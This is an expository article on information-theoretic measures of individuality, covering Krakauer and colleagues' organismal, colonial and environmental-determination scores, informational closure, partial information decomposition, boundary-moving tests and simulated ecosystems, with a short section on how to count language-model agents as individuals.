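# Information-theoretic individuality and the detection of agent boundaries in coupled systems

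## Systems, environments and the measures of dependence between them

Information-theoretic individuality is an approach in theoretical biology and complex systems research for identifying individuals, such as organisms or colonies, by how their parts behave over time, without giving special standing to skins, membranes or genes. Its measures come from information theory, the mathematics of communication that Claude Shannon founded in 1948. Researchers taking a related approach look for a Markov blanket, a set of variables whose state, once known, makes the variables inside the blanket statistically independent of those outside. Both approaches grew out of questions about living things, but their formulas contain no biology. In Quanta Magazine's *What Is an Individual?*, the evolutionary theorist David Krakauer, a founder of information-theoretic individuality, counts companies, cities and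 artificial intelligence among the possible individuals.

### Why membranes and replication fail as criteria

People usually identify organisms by a physical boundary or the ability to reproduce. In many ant species most workers never reproduce, and a colony can split into groups that occupy separate patches of ground, so no single boundary encloses it. The colony still adapts as a whole when its surroundings change. Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020), in *The information theory of individuality*, conclude that something can be an individual without replicating. Viruses do replicate, but only inside a host cell, whose machinery makes most of the proteins they need. An active virus consists largely of parts that the host's genes encode, so any boundary around it has to divide the cell's chemistry.

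In other cases it is unclear how many individuals there are. A lichen is a fungus living with algae or photosynthesising bacteria, and biologists can defend counting it as one, two or three individuals. A grove of aspens that spread by cloning contains many trees but is usually one plant genetically. In the early 1990s a team reported that a fungus in Michigan was a single individual weighing more than ten tons and more than 1,500 years old, because scattered samples had nearly identical genes. Other biologists dispute the claim. Even a human body contains about 37 trillion microbes alongside its 30 trillion human cells, according to figures cited by Krakauer and colleagues.

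The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Individuals* reports that the historians Scott Lidgard and Lynne Nyhart found 23 criteria for biological individuality in a survey of two centuries of literature. The most common was the causal integration or cohesion of the parts. This criterion concerns what the parts do to one another, so it could apply to things without a skin. The philosopher John Dupré takes a more radical view, based on lichens, that all three ways of counting the individuals in a lichen are correct, each for a different purpose.

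Krakauer and colleagues start from the general problem of holding together over time, and treat membranes as one way that particular systems solve it. They define an individual as an aggregate that carries information from its own past into its future. It follows that individuality comes in degrees and can occur at any scale, and that one individual can be inside another, as a cell is inside a body. Their ideal is a procedure that visitors to an exoplanet could use to detect individuals with almost no prior idea of what life there looks like.

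Such a procedure would take a record of many variables over time, for example chemical concentrations or the firing rates of neurons, and divide the variables into two sets, the candidate individual (the system) and everything else (the environment). Krakauer and colleagues offered measures for scoring a proposed division and left the search algorithm to future work. Researchers must also choose which variables to record and how far apart in time to take the readings, and Krakauer and colleagues concede that the regularities are unlikely to show up over very short or very long intervals. Dupré's point has some force here, since the same method could identify different individuals from two sensible choices of variables.

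### A coupled system and its update rule

The smallest useful example has two variables, a system and its environment, each with the value 0 or 1. Let S and E be their present states and S' and E' their next states. The two form a coupled system when the next state of each depends on the present state of the other. In general, the system's update rule is a table that gives the probability of each next state s' for every pair of present states (s, e). Krakauer and colleagues write this table as φ(e, s; s') and the environment's table as ψ(s, e; e'). Given the starting states, the two tables generate the history one step at a time. An observer with a long record can recover the tables by counting how often each next state follows each pair, provided that every pair occurs often enough.

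The measures below require a probability for each state as well as an update rule. Suppose a system ignores its environment, switches from 0 to 1 with probability 0.1 at each step, and switches from 1 to 0 with probability 0.3. Whatever its first state, the probability that it is at 1 converges to 0.25. Once there, the probability one step later is 0.25 × 0.7 (it was at 1 and stayed) plus 0.75 × 0.1 (it was at 0 and switched), which is again 0.25. A distribution that doesn't change with time is called a steady state, although the system itself keeps switching between 0 and 1.

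### Entropy, mutual information and the chain rule

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. For a variable S with possible values s₁, s₂ and so on,

H(S) = −Σ P(sᵢ) log₂ P(sᵢ).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a variable that never changes has an entropy of 0. The switching bit, which equals 1 a quarter of the time, has an entropy of 0.81 bits.

Mutual information is the amount by which knowledge of one variable reduces the entropy of another:

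I(S';S) = H(S') − H(S'|S).

Here H(S'|S) is the average uncertainty about the next state once the present state is known. For the switching bit this is 0.57 bits, so the present state provides 0.24 bits of information about the next. Mutual information is symmetric in the two variables and is zero exactly when they are independent.

Conditional mutual information is the same quantity for an observer who already knows a third variable. What the environment adds for someone who knows the system's state is

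I(S';E|S) = H(S'|S) − H(S'|S,E).

The chain rule joins the two. The information that S and E together give about S' is what one of them gives alone plus what the other adds, and the sum is the same in either order:

I(S';S,E) = I(S';S) + I(S';E|S) = I(S';E) + I(S';S|E).

Krakauer and colleagues build their three measures of individuality from the terms of these two sums. The table gives these terms in bits for four update rules, where S and E are independent fair coins.

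| Rule for S' | S alone | E adds to S | E alone | S adds to E | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S' = S (the system keeps its state) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| S' = E (the system copies the environment) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| S' = S and E (1 only if both are 1) | 0.31 | 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.5 | 0.81 |
| S' = S xor E (1 if exactly one is 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the last row, the XOR rule, neither S nor E alone gives any information about S', but together they determine it. If S is 1, for example, S' is 0 when E is 1 and 1 when E is 0, and since E is a fair coin, knowing S does not help predict S'. The same holds if S is 0, or if an observer knows E but not S. Researchers use the word synergy for information that several variables give only jointly, and *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (2012) treats XOR as its canonical example. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in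 AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, propose that a group of AI agents shows emergent behaviour only if it carries synergistic information about the outcome of its task. An analyst who looked for individuals by checking variables one pair at a time would find S' unrelated to S and unrelated to E, and might wrongly discard both.

The order of the terms in the chain rule can matter a great deal. If E in the first row were an exact copy of S instead of a separate coin, the total would still be 1 bit. The analyst would attribute the whole bit to whichever variable was counted first, system or environment, and the other would add nothing. In general, any information the two share goes to the one counted first, and the formula provides no basis for choosing the order.

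These measures also depend on how probable each state is. If the XOR rule stays the same but E is 1 only a tenth of the time, S' usually equals S, and the present state gives 0.53 bits about the next, where it gave none before. A system can therefore look self-sustaining in a quiet environment but not in a variable one, even though its mechanism is the same in both.

### Conditional independence and colliders

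Two variables are conditionally independent given a third when their mutual information conditional on the third is zero. Suppose Ann tosses a fair coin and tells Ben the result, and Ben passes it on to Carol. Ann's result and what Carol hears share one bit of mutual information. But if we already know what Ben heard, learning Ann's result tells us nothing more about what Carol hears. Ben's message screens off Ann's result from Carol's, and a Markov blanket is a set of variables that screens off other variables from each other in this way. In the coupled systems described above, S' and E' are conditionally independent given the present states S and E, because φ and ψ make separate random draws.

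Knowing a third variable can also make two independent variables dependent. *Inferring Causal Relationships Between Risk Factors and Outcomes* illustrates this for a collider, a variable with two causes, using a clinic for ear, nose and throat complaints. Suppose that ear and throat infections occur independently in the population, each with a probability of 10%, and that people attend the clinic exactly when they have at least one of the two. Among the patients, everyone without an ear infection has a throat infection, but only 10% of those with an ear infection do. This dependence appears because the observer looks only at people who came to the clinic, even though neither infection affects the other.

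*A Synergistic Perspective on Multivariate Computation and Causality in Complex Systems* makes the same point with film stars, for whom either acting talent or good looks might be enough for stardom. It treats the resulting dependence as a relation among three variables that is not present in any pair of them. XOR has the same structure, since S and E are independent coin flips, S' is their common effect, and anyone who learns S' can work out E from S. In a coupled system every next state with two causes is a collider, so an analyst who looks for a boundary by holding variables fixed can make two mistakes. Holding a go-between like Ben fixed hides a real chain of influence, and holding a common effect fixed produces a dependence where no influence exists.

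### Observing and intervening

All the quantities so far describe what an observer sees when nobody interferes. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced separate notation for interventions. In *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions* (2013), he writes P(y|X = x) for the probability of y after observing that X equals x, and P(y|do(X = x)) for its probability when somebody deliberately holds X at x. An intervention replaces the mechanism that normally produces X with a fixed value and leaves every other mechanism alone (*Directed Information*, 2026). Two variables with a common cause can be perfectly dependent even if intervening on one doesn't change the other.

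Passive observation can fail to distinguish a system that stores its own state from one that copies its environment, which matters for individuality. Suppose a fair coin sets a one-bit environment E at the start, and E then stays fixed. A one-bit system S copies E at every step, so its next state is S' = E. After the first step S always equals E, and so S' always equals S. Over many runs the mutual information between S and S' is one bit, the same as for a system that stores its own state. If an experimenter then flips S, a system with its own memory would keep the new value, but this one returns to E at the next step. Passive recording after the first step cannot reveal this difference, however long it continues, because S and E never differ in the record.

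### What a language-model agent consists of

A language-model agent is a running copy of a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next) that acts through tools such as a web browser or a code editor. The model's weights are the numbers set by training, and thousands of copies may run on the same weights. The agent's context is the text it currently works from: instructions, the conversation so far, and the results of its tool calls. Some agents also have a memory outside the model that they read and write, and several agents may share one. One could therefore count several different things, and *This Is So Claude!* (2026) distinguishes the abstract model, a single run of it, the conversation, and the larger scaffold of software around them.

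Hardware does not settle how many individuals there are when a language model runs. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) point out in *Where is the Mind?* that successive steps of one conversation may run on servers in New York, Texas and California, and that one processor may serve several conversations at once. They end with three strong candidates for an individual. Two are new and rest on the personas, or characters, that a model adopts. The third, which they rank first among earlier proposals, is the model as it runs on a single conversation, wherever the computing happens. The philosopher Jonathan Birch had objected that only the transcript and the shared weights link one step to the next, which he thinks is too little for anything to persist. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the model also carries forward internal results for every earlier word or word fragment. In Meta's Llama 3 70B, the prediction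 at position 101 draws on 64,000 such links to earlier positions. Their reply concerns how rich the connection is within one conversation and leaves open how to treat several copies that work together.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, consider groups of copies because courts will need to know which agent caused a harm. They imagine an assistant that starts seventeen copies of itself to improve a home internet connection, consults another company's model and sends out a cluster of small, cheap models that no longer exist by the time the police get involved. The assistant and its copies might be one agent, because they began identical, or eighteen, because each has its own task and memory. Arbel and colleagues would group the copies by common goals, but they admit that behaviour is a poor guide to goals because two copies can act alike for different ends. Mutual information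 calls for the same caution. If two copies receive the same changing instructions, this common cause will correlate their outputs even if they exchange no messages.

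## Three measures of how a system carries information into its own future

The chain rule gives no basis for choosing whether to count the system or the environment first, and Krakauer and colleagues keep both orders. Each order gives a score for how far a system determines its own future. They treat the two scores as measures of two forms of individuality, one typical of organisms and the other of colonies. Three of the paper's five authors had met the same problem in the 2000s, when they tried to measure autonomy.

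### The autonomy measure of 2008

Many disciplines treat autonomy as a basic concept, but few researchers have tried to measure it, according to *Autonomy* (2008), by Nils Bertschinger, Eckehard Olbrich, Nihat Ay and Jürgen Jost. They tentatively proposed the mutual information between successive states of a system, conditional on the history of its environment:

A_m = I(S';S | E, E₋₁, …, E₋ₘ).

Here E₋₁ is the environment's state one step before E, and m is the number of earlier states the analyst includes.

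A weathervane shows why A_m is conditioned on the environment. Suppose the wind has two directions and keeps its direction from one step to the next with probability 0.9. The vane's next position always matches the wind's present direction, so S' = E. The vane's present position gives 0.53 bits about its next position, although the vane has no memory. The information comes entirely from the persistence of the wind. Given E, the vane's present position adds nothing, so A_m is 0.

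Conditioning on the environment gives a worse answer when the system influences the environment instead. Suppose an animal has two nests, stays where it is with probability 0.9 at each step, and leaves fresh scent at the nest it occupied one step ago, so that E' = S. Its present nest again gives 0.53 bits about its next one. If the analyst conditions on the scent, the figure drops to 0.21, because the scent already reveals where the animal was. This subtracts information that the animal put into its surroundings. *Autonomy* therefore recommends ignoring the environment when the system fully controls it, and using plain I(S';S).

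The conditional measure suits the opposite extreme, a system that can't influence its environment. The published abstract adds that the environment must not interact synergetically with the system, a condition missing from the abstract of an earlier working paper by Ay, Bertschinger and colleagues. Under the XOR rule, for instance, neither the system nor the environment determines the next state alone, so there is no good reason to credit either one.

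Most living things both influence their surroundings and respond to them. *Autonomy* concedes that in these cases the correlations leave it ambiguous which side caused what. An analyst who knows the interaction structure can use a "causal" version of the measure, which removes the ambiguity except where the interaction is synergetic. Bertschinger and his co-authors tried their measure on simple automata, an agent moving in space, gliders (small patterns that travel across the Game of Life), and a 1974 computer model of a self-producing cell.

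The analyst must also decide how much of the environment's history to condition on. Imagine a camera that stores the last two frames of a scene, where each frame is one random bit. If we condition only on the present scene, the camera's state gives one bit of information about its next state, because it already holds the older of the two frames that the next state will contain. It gives none if we also condition on the previous scene. *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata* (Albantakis, 2021) raises as an open question whether such a memory of past surroundings should count as autonomy. Krakauer and colleagues define their scores using only the present state of the environment, so in their theory the memory counts.

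Ingel, Makkeh and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent’s Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment*, chose between the two measures for programs that learn by trial and error from rewards. They considered the unconditional measure suitable for an agent that collects food on a five-by-five grid, because it changes its surroundings by eating. Another agent learns to imitate a repeating sequence that its actions don't affect, so they preferred the conditional measure for it. They based both choices on how they knew the environments worked, which an observer on an exoplanet would not know.

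### Deriving A*, A and nC

The quantity to divide up is the total from the chain rule, I(S';S,E) = H(S') − H(S'|S,E). Inserting H(S'|S) between the two entropies counts the system first, and inserting H(S'|E) counts the environment first. Each order gives a sum of two terms. Krakauer and colleagues name three of the four terms and leave I(S';E) without a name:

- organismal individuality, A* = I(S';S)
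- colonial individuality, A = I(S';S|E)
- environmental determination, nC = I(S';E|S).

A* is the 2008 measure for a system that controls its surroundings, and A is the conditional measure with m = 0. The first order of counting assumes that regularities in the system's behaviour come from the system. Krakauer and colleagues called this "genomic determination" in their 2014 preprint, with heredity in mind, and "endogenous determination" in the published paper. The second order suits systems driven more by gradients in the environment than by their own history.

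Because both sums equal the same total,

A* + nC = A + I(S';E).

The weathervane has A* = 0.53, A = 0 and nC = 0.47. The animal with two nests has A* = 0.53, A = 0.21 and nC = 0. A* is the same for both, so it cannot distinguish a system that holds its own state from one that follows a steady environment.

### Informational closure

A system with nC = 0 is informationally closed, meaning that someone who knows its present state can't predict its next state any better by also looking at the environment. *Towards designing artificial universes for artificial agents under interaction closure* (2014) traces the idea to a 2006 paper by Bertschinger and colleagues, who wanted to make precise an old notion in systems theory, a system that can be described without mentioning its surroundings.

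A closed system can still be affected by its environment. A plant with an accurate internal clock responds to the sunrise, but if the clock predicts the sunrise, an observer who knows the clock's state learns nothing more about the plant's next state by watching the sky. Albantakis calls closure trivial when the system is independent of its environment. The plant's closure is non-trivial because I(S';E) is high and nC is zero.

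The 2014 preprint proves that closure implies a second property, which its authors call sufficiency: the system's present state contains everything that its own past could contribute to the prediction. Let S₋₁ be the state before S. Given S and E, the earlier state adds nothing, because the update rule uses only S and E. The chain rule then gives

nC = I(S';S₋₁|S) + I(S';E|S,S₋₁).

Neither term on the right can be negative, so if nC is zero, both are zero.

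A researcher who has a record of the system but not of its environment can sometimes still show that the system is not closed. If the system's earlier states improve the prediction of its next state beyond what its present state provides, the system is not closed, and nC is at least as large as the improvement. If they don't, the system may still not be closed. The weathervane's earlier positions add nothing to the prediction from its present one, yet its nC is 0.47.

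### Shared, unique and complementary information

The difference between A* and A comes from information that an observer could obtain from either side, or only from both. Partial information decomposition, a method that Williams and Beer introduced in 2010, splits the total into four parts. Shared information is available from S or from E. Unique information is available from only one of them, which gives two parts, one for S and one for E. Complementary information is another name for synergy. The terms of the chain rule then become

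A* = shared + unique to S
A = complementary + unique to S
nC = complementary + unique to E
I(S';E) = shared + unique to E.

Krakauer and colleagues interpret each part biologically. Shared information reflects adaptation, such as what an organism has learned or inherited about its environment. Information unique to the system is private memory, and complementary information is regulation, in which the response to a condition depends on the system's state. In their interpretation, organisms combine adaptation with private memory and score high on A*. Many microbes share little information with their surroundings and survive by constantly adjusting, so they score high on A.

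Ordinary information theory supplies only three independent numbers for four unknowns. In the AND rule from the previous section, each coin alone gives 0.31 bits, and learning the second coin adds another 0.5. If the shared part is 0, each coin has 0.31 bits of unique information and the complementary part is 0.19. If the shared part is 0.31, neither coin has any unique information and the complementary part is 0.5. Any shared part between 0 and 0.31 also fits the data.

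The split requires a definition of one part, and researchers have proposed many. Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge that the choice is disputed and offer the split as an aid to intuition. Two years later, Ingel and colleagues wrote that a unifying measure was still missing, and they ran their analysis with two different ones. The values of A*, A and nC do not depend on this choice, but claims about how much of a colony's score is regulation and how much is memory do.

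The difference A* − A is also unaffected by the dispute, because the information unique to S cancels, leaving shared minus complementary information. Bertschinger and colleagues had named it non-trivial informational closure, or NTIC, and had proposed it as a sign that a system models its environment. Using it does not require finding a model inside the system. The 2020 paper calls it environmental coding and interprets a high value as nature dominating nurture, since the system already carries the information it would otherwise have to gain through interaction.

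Biehl and Kanai (2020), in *Non-trivial informational closure of a Bayesian hyperparameter*, tested this on a process that counts the outcomes of repeated independent draws. A Bayesian learner (one that updates probabilities as evidence arrives) needs only this count to estimate the odds, so the process does come to model its source. Suppose the source is a fair coin. After two tosses the count has 1.5 bits of entropy, and each toss adds 1 bit, so NTIC computed over all past tosses is 0.5 bits. NTIC then grows without limit, as a measure of modelling should, but the process never becomes closed, because the count cannot predict the next toss.

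The 2020 definition of NTIC uses only the environment's present state. Under this definition, the same counter has an NTIC of −0.5 after two tosses, and the value approaches −1 as the tosses continue. The result again depends on how much history is included, and in this example the sign changes.

The measure associated with colonies also changed between the preprint and the published paper. In 2014, Krakauer and colleagues expected organisms to score high on A and colonies on A* − A, reasoning that a colony and its surroundings interact synergistically. Their formula doesn't support this, since synergy lowers A* − A, and the same preprint gives XOR as the standard example of A* falling below A. The published version assigns colonies to A, which synergy raises. This is more consistent, but the change suggests that the names "organismal" and "colonial" are the authors' interpretations of the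 formulas, and they are worth checking against cases.

### Four one-bit cases

In each case below, the system has one bit, both values are equally likely, and the present states completely determine the next state. The whole bit then falls into a single part of the decomposition, so all decomposition formulas that rule out negative parts give the same result.

| Case | A* | A | nC | Where the bit belongs |
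|---|---|---|---|---|
| S keeps its own bit, E is random | 1 | 1 | 0 | unique to S |
| S copies a random E | 0 | 0 | 1 | unique to E |
| S' = S xor a random E | 0 | 1 | 1 | complementary |
| S and E always equal and unchanging | 1 | 0 | 0 | shared |

A dormant seed that carries one of two variants of a gene through the winter resembles the system that keeps its own bit, because the weather does not affect which variant is there in spring. A pebble with one of two colours would score the same as the seed on all three measures.

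The weathervane becomes the copying case if the wind changes at random at every step. Its next position depends entirely on the wind, and its present position does not help predict the next one. All the measures then match the common-sense view that the vane does nothing to maintain its own state.

XOR describes a lizard with two basking rocks that moves to the other rock whenever something disturbs it. If a fair coin flip decides whether a disturbance occurs at each step, neither the lizard's present rock nor the disturbance alone predicts its next rock. A is 1 bit because predicting the next rock requires the present rock even when the disturbance is known, and nC is 1 bit because it requires the disturbance even when the present rock is known. Both measures count the same bit, so A and nC should never be added together.

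The fourth case is like a population of mice whose coats match the ground, dark on lava and pale on sand. The ground and coat colours at each site stay the same over time. Across many sites, the coat colour of one generation gives a full bit of information about that of the next, so organismal individuality is at its maximum (A* = 1). But the ground colour gives the same bit, so an observer who knows it learns nothing more from the mice, and colonial individuality is zero (A = 0). As with the bit that copied a fixed environment in the previous section, only an intervention could show whether the mice inherit their colour or take it from the ground.

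### The two-unit model

Real systems are noisier and mix the four cases. Krakauer and colleagues illustrate their scores with two units, a system and an environment, each in state −1 or +1. The probability that the system's next state is +1 is

1 / (1 + exp(−2(δ + αs + βe + γse))).

The parameter α sets how strongly the system follows its own last state, and β sets how strongly it follows the environment. The parameter γ sets the effect of the product se, which is +1 when the two states agree and −1 when they differ. The parameter δ is a constant bias. The environment has a rule of the same form. In one set of runs, all its couplings are zero, so it takes either state with equal probability at every step. In the other, its α is 2, so it repeats its last state 98% of the time. The system has no influence on the environment in either set.

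The authors report that when γ is 0 and coupling is strong, organismal and colonial individuality are both easy to detect but hard to tell apart. When the environment is random, the formula shows which coupling is responsible. With all other parameters at zero, setting α to 2 makes A* and A both 0.87 bits and nC 0, while setting β to 2 makes A* and A both 0 and nC 0.87 bits.

The second result changes a great deal when the environment has memory. With β still at 2 and the other system parameters still at zero, A* rises from 0 to 0.70, nC falls from 0.87 to 0.17, and A stays at 0. Krakauer and colleagues describe this as the system adapting to its environment and internalising the flow of information from it. But the system's update rule is the same in both runs and has no term for the system's own past. Only the environment has changed, from random to steady. An organism that has evolved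 to match its surroundings and a weathervane in a steady wind can therefore have the same organismal score for different reasons, and only A, which is zero here, shows that the system contributes nothing of its own.

As γ rises to 5, colonial and organismal individuality diverge. Colonial individuality is highest where α and β are low, because the next state there depends almost entirely on the combination of the two present states. Organismal individuality disappears except at high α. Environmental determination becomes almost indistinguishable from colonial individuality because both include complementary information, which dominates.

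At the extreme point, where α and β are 0 and γ is 5, the system's next state is almost certainly +1 if the two present states agree and −1 if they differ. This is the XOR rule with relabelled outputs, and the scores are A* = 0 and A = nC = 0.999. With α and β held at 0, the total information rises from zero to its maximum as γ increases from 0, which fits the paper's remark that γ reverses the pattern of the total.

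### Whether environmental determination is a form of individuality

The abstract of the 2020 paper lists a "driven form" of individuality, measured by nC, beside the organismal and colonial forms. The scores above are evidence against counting it as individuality. The paper defines an individual as something that carries information from its own past into its future, but the vane in a random wind carries none and still has the highest possible nC.

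In the 2014 preprint, Krakauer and colleagues interpreted a high nC in the opposite way. They wrote that it suggests "the wrong unit of analysis", a collection of poorly integrated parts that one can explain only by invoking everything outside it. The published paper defends the driven form with the example of vortices, which temperature gradients produce in a fluid. It argues that the environment has a memory, which generates structure. But a lasting gradient is an environment with memory, and such an environment lowers nC in the two-unit model. If the gradient holds a vortex steady, the vortex's present state predicts its next one, and the environment can add little to that prediction. The unnamed term, I(S';E), would better reflect the gradient's role.

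Krakauer and colleagues also write that a system with minimal nC is insensitive to its environment and so neither organismal nor colonial. But the one-bit system that keeps its own state has nC = 0 and the maximum score on both other measures. Their comment on closure also shows that nC = 0 does not imply insensitivity. It seems better to read nC as a measure of how much a system's future depends on things outside it that it does not already reflect. They use it this way when they discuss enlarging a system, where they count a fall in nC as evidence that the analyst has captured more of the individual.

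### Why individuality comes in degrees

All three scores vary continuously, as Krakauer and colleagues intended. One reason is that yes-or-no criteria tend to be modelled on one kind of thing, usually a replicating cell or organism, and to include its particular features in the definition. A protected germ line or a coordinated immune response may be a good sign of individuality in an animal, but it is a poor test for a society. Researchers can apply the same continuous measure to an organelle, a cell and a population, and compare the results.

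In the preprint, Krakauer and colleagues add that biologists already accept degrees of individuality. Blood cells act more independently than neurons, although both are cells inside one body. Evolution gives another reason to treat individuality as a matter of degree, because a long-lived aggregate might later develop the ability to replicate and become a unit of natural selection. They suggest that low scores could identify such "pre-individuals" and high scores full individuals, whereas a strict criterion would detect nothing until the transition was complete.

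A score in bits is hard to interpret alone. A system with more possible states can carry more bits, and Albantakis points out that values estimated from an agent's observed activity depend on the environments it acts in, so they aren't intrinsic to the agent. The theory also sets no threshold above which something counts as an individual, but researchers can compare candidates within the same setting.

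Rajpal, von Stengel and colleagues (2025, *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems*) did this with a simulated ecosystem in which each species' success depends on the populations of the others and offspring can mutate into new species. For each mutation rate, they ran 10,000 simulations of 100,000 generations. They computed the organismal score for 10,000 combinations of species at each group size, then normalised the scores by group size because the raw score never falls when species are added to a group.

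At low mutation rates, groups of three to nine species predicted their own future better, relative to their size, than single species did. The best size was five or six up to a mutation rate of 0.03, and three at 0.04. At 0.042 and 0.045 single species scored highest, and above about 0.05 no stable populations formed and the scores fell to zero. Measures that take the environment into account showed the same pattern. The simulation has no rules about groups, so the grouping comes from how species affect one another's reproduction. The results show which group size scores best at a given mutation rate, but they set no minimum score for an individual.

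## Moving the boundary: which parts belong to the individual

All three scores depend on a prior division into system and environment. To look for a better division, Krakauer and colleagues propose moving a variable from the environment into the system and recomputing the scores. The update rules stay the same, so any change in a score comes from moving the boundary. If the enlarged system carries no more information into its future than the old one did, they conclude that adding the variable was unnecessary.

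### How the scores change

Let D be the variable that moves and R the rest of the environment. Before the move, the system is S and the environment is D and R together. Afterwards the system is S and D, and the environment is R. A prime again marks a next state. The chain rule gives each new score as the old one plus corrections:

- new A* = A* + I(D';S|S') + I(S',D';D|S)
- new A = A + I(S';D|R) + I(D';S,D|R,S')
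- new nC = nC − I(S';D|S) + I(D';R|S,D,S').

When D moves into the system, the formula for nC subtracts D's influence on S, which used to cross the boundary and now lies inside it. It adds R's influence on D, which used to stay within the environment and now crosses the boundary. The system becomes more closed only if the formula subtracts more than it adds. For example, if S' = S xor D and D copies a random bit R, moving D into the system subtracts one bit and adds another, so nC stays at 1.

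The corrections to A* and A are all mutual informations, which cannot be negative. Neither score can therefore fall when the system grows, and no division can score higher than the one that puts every variable in the system. Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge this and write that a precise boundary would need a penalty on system size, but they do not propose one. Doubrovinski (2026), in *Individuality from information and intervention*, similarly notes that for patterns on a grid, the whole grid "would trivially be one individual" without some constraint.

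### The double test

Unlike A* and A, environmental determination (nC) can rise or fall as the system expands. Krakauer and colleagues therefore consider it together with individuality, and if individuality rises while nC falls, they see reason to believe that the analyst has captured more of the individual.

Neither change is enough alone. A* also rises when the analyst adds something irrelevant that happens to persist. Bourrat (2024) points out in *Adding causality to the information-theoretic perspective on individuality* that nC can be low in a system that predicts its own future very badly. For example, a bit that takes a random value at every step has nC = 0 and A* = 0.

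The table applies the test to one-bit systems. Each entry gives the score before and after the move.

| Variable added | A* | A | nC | Does it pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random E, to S' = S xor E | 0 → 1 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 0 | Yes |
| A random bit, to a bit that keeps itself | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 | 0 → 0 | No |
| A persisting bit, to an unrelated persisting bit | 1 → 2 | 1 → 2 | 0 → 0 | No |
| A random wind, to the weathervane that copies it | 0 → 1 | 0 → 1 | 1 → 0 | Yes |

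In the XOR case, S and E together determine the next state of S, and E supplies one bit of information that S alone does not. Moving E inside the boundary shifts that bit from nC to A*, so the test includes E. A random bit added to a persisting bit predicts nothing and influences nothing, so every correction is zero and we should leave it out. Joining two unrelated persisting bits doubles A*, but the gain is only what the second bit would have scored by itself. Joining them removes no outside influence, so nC gives no reason to do it.

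The weathervane is a problem for the test because its scores improve as much as those of the XOR system, which would make the wind part of the vane. Bourrat argues that something is not an individual if its surroundings passively reconstruct it and it has no power to change its own future. It seems odd that adding those surroundings to the vane would make it one.

The choice of score matters too, because Krakauer and colleagues ask only for a rise in "a suitable individuality measure". If we use A instead of A*, the XOR case fails because A was already at its maximum, but the weathervane still passes. Failure seems the better result for the lizard that changes rocks when something disturbs it, because few people would count the disturbance as part of the lizard.

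The test also does not prevent a system from expanding to include every variable. S and E together carry A* + nC of information about S', and a system that contains all the variables carries at least that much information about its own future. Expanding S to include everything therefore raises A* by at least the old value of nC, while nC drops to zero because no environment is left. This expansion passes the test whenever S is even slightly open. If we move one variable at a time, the expansion may stop earlier, as in the example where D copies R, but then the result depends on the order of the moves.

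### Ways of charging for size

A fixed penalty of c bits per variable, the simplest choice, fails on the cases in the table. The XOR system scores −c alone and 1 − 2c with its environment, so the pair scores higher when c is below 1. A persisting bit scores 1 − c alone and 2 − 2c with an unrelated partner, so that pair also scores higher when c is below 1. No value of c groups the XOR system with its environment while keeping the persisting bit separate from its partner.

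Dividing A* by the number of variables does slightly better. The XOR score rises from 0 to 0.5 when E joins, and the persisting bit's score falls from 1 to 0.5 when a random bit joins. But two unrelated persisting bits together score 1, the same as either one alone.

Another option is integrated information, which Rajpal and colleagues apply to a species and its environment. It is the mutual information between the present and next states of the whole, minus the same quantity for each part. It gives 1 for the XOR pair and 0 for the two unrelated bits, so it agrees with the double test on both without a separate penalty. It also gives 1 for the weathervane and the wind. Strongly correlated parts can make it negative, because the subtraction counts their common information twice. For example, it gives −1 for two bits that are always equal and never change. Rajpal and colleagues therefore report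 a revised version, which adds back the smallest amount of information that any part's present state gives about any part's next state. This version gives 0 for the equal bits.

Doubrovinski penalizes a region for the length of its description as well as its size. He works with cellular automata, which are grids of cells that update by a fixed rule from the states of nearby cells. A later region counts as the descendant of an earlier one only if a short computer program can locate it from what is known about the earlier region. It must also be connected and nearly as small as possible while still preserving the effects of changes made to the earlier region. A large square has a short description, but a hundred scattered cells, each chosen because it happens to contain some of the right information, need a long one, so the penalty excludes them. No general procedure can compute the length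 of the shortest program for a given task, so in practice an analyst would have to use upper bounds.

The computing and measuring that predictions require can also favour larger units. Bourrat (2023), in *A coarse-graining account of individuality*, observes that Krakauer and colleagues consider only the accuracy of predictions, whereas a 2016 method by Eric Libby and colleagues also accounts for the computing and measuring needed to make them. Libby and colleagues applied their method to a model of lichens with two species of fungus and two of alga, and showed that when computing power is limited, a coarser description of the population can be preferable despite some loss of accuracy.

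In Bourrat's example, an observer who can perform 100 operations, at one per entity per step, can follow ten entities for ten steps. If the entities are grouped into two collectives, the observer can follow the collectives for fifty steps. Bourrat thinks biologists treat multicellular organisms as real units because nobody could predict their evolution over long periods by tracking every cell. But how far an observer can predict depends on their computing resources, so two observers with different computers could draw different boundaries around the same cells.

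### A trial on simulated ecosystems

Rajpal and colleagues have made the fullest test of these scores on a system with many parts. They used the Tangled Nature model, in which a string of ten binary digits defines each species, giving 1,024 possible species. Each possible interaction between two species exists with a probability of 0.25, and its strength is a random number between −1 and 1. Reproduction depends on these interactions and is less likely when the total population is large.

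The populations never settle into a steady state, because new mutants repeatedly break up stable communities. Estimating the mutual information from one long run would therefore mix periods governed by different probabilities, so Rajpal and colleagues estimated it at each generation across all their runs at a given mutation rate. They built groups by adding species in order of population, starting with the most abundant, so that groups of different sizes would be comparable. They represented a group's environment by a single number, the total population of all the other species.

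They define an individual as a subsystem that predicts its own future better than any of its parts and predicts less well when anything is added. They say they divide by group size because the estimates have a bias that grows with the number of variables, but the definition also cannot work without this division. The bias can be large. If an analyst flips ten fair coins at each of a million steps and estimates the probabilities by counting, the coins will appear to share about 0.86 bits of information with their next state, although the true figure is zero.

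If the species in a group did not affect one another, the group's score would be the sum of its members' scores, and its score per species would be their average. A higher score per species is therefore evidence that the populations in a group help to predict one another. Rajpal and colleagues supported this reading with a control experiment in which they gave every interaction the same weight and found no organisation beyond pairs. In the original model, the high-scoring groups of six had strongly asymmetric interactions, with a marked predator–prey relationship.

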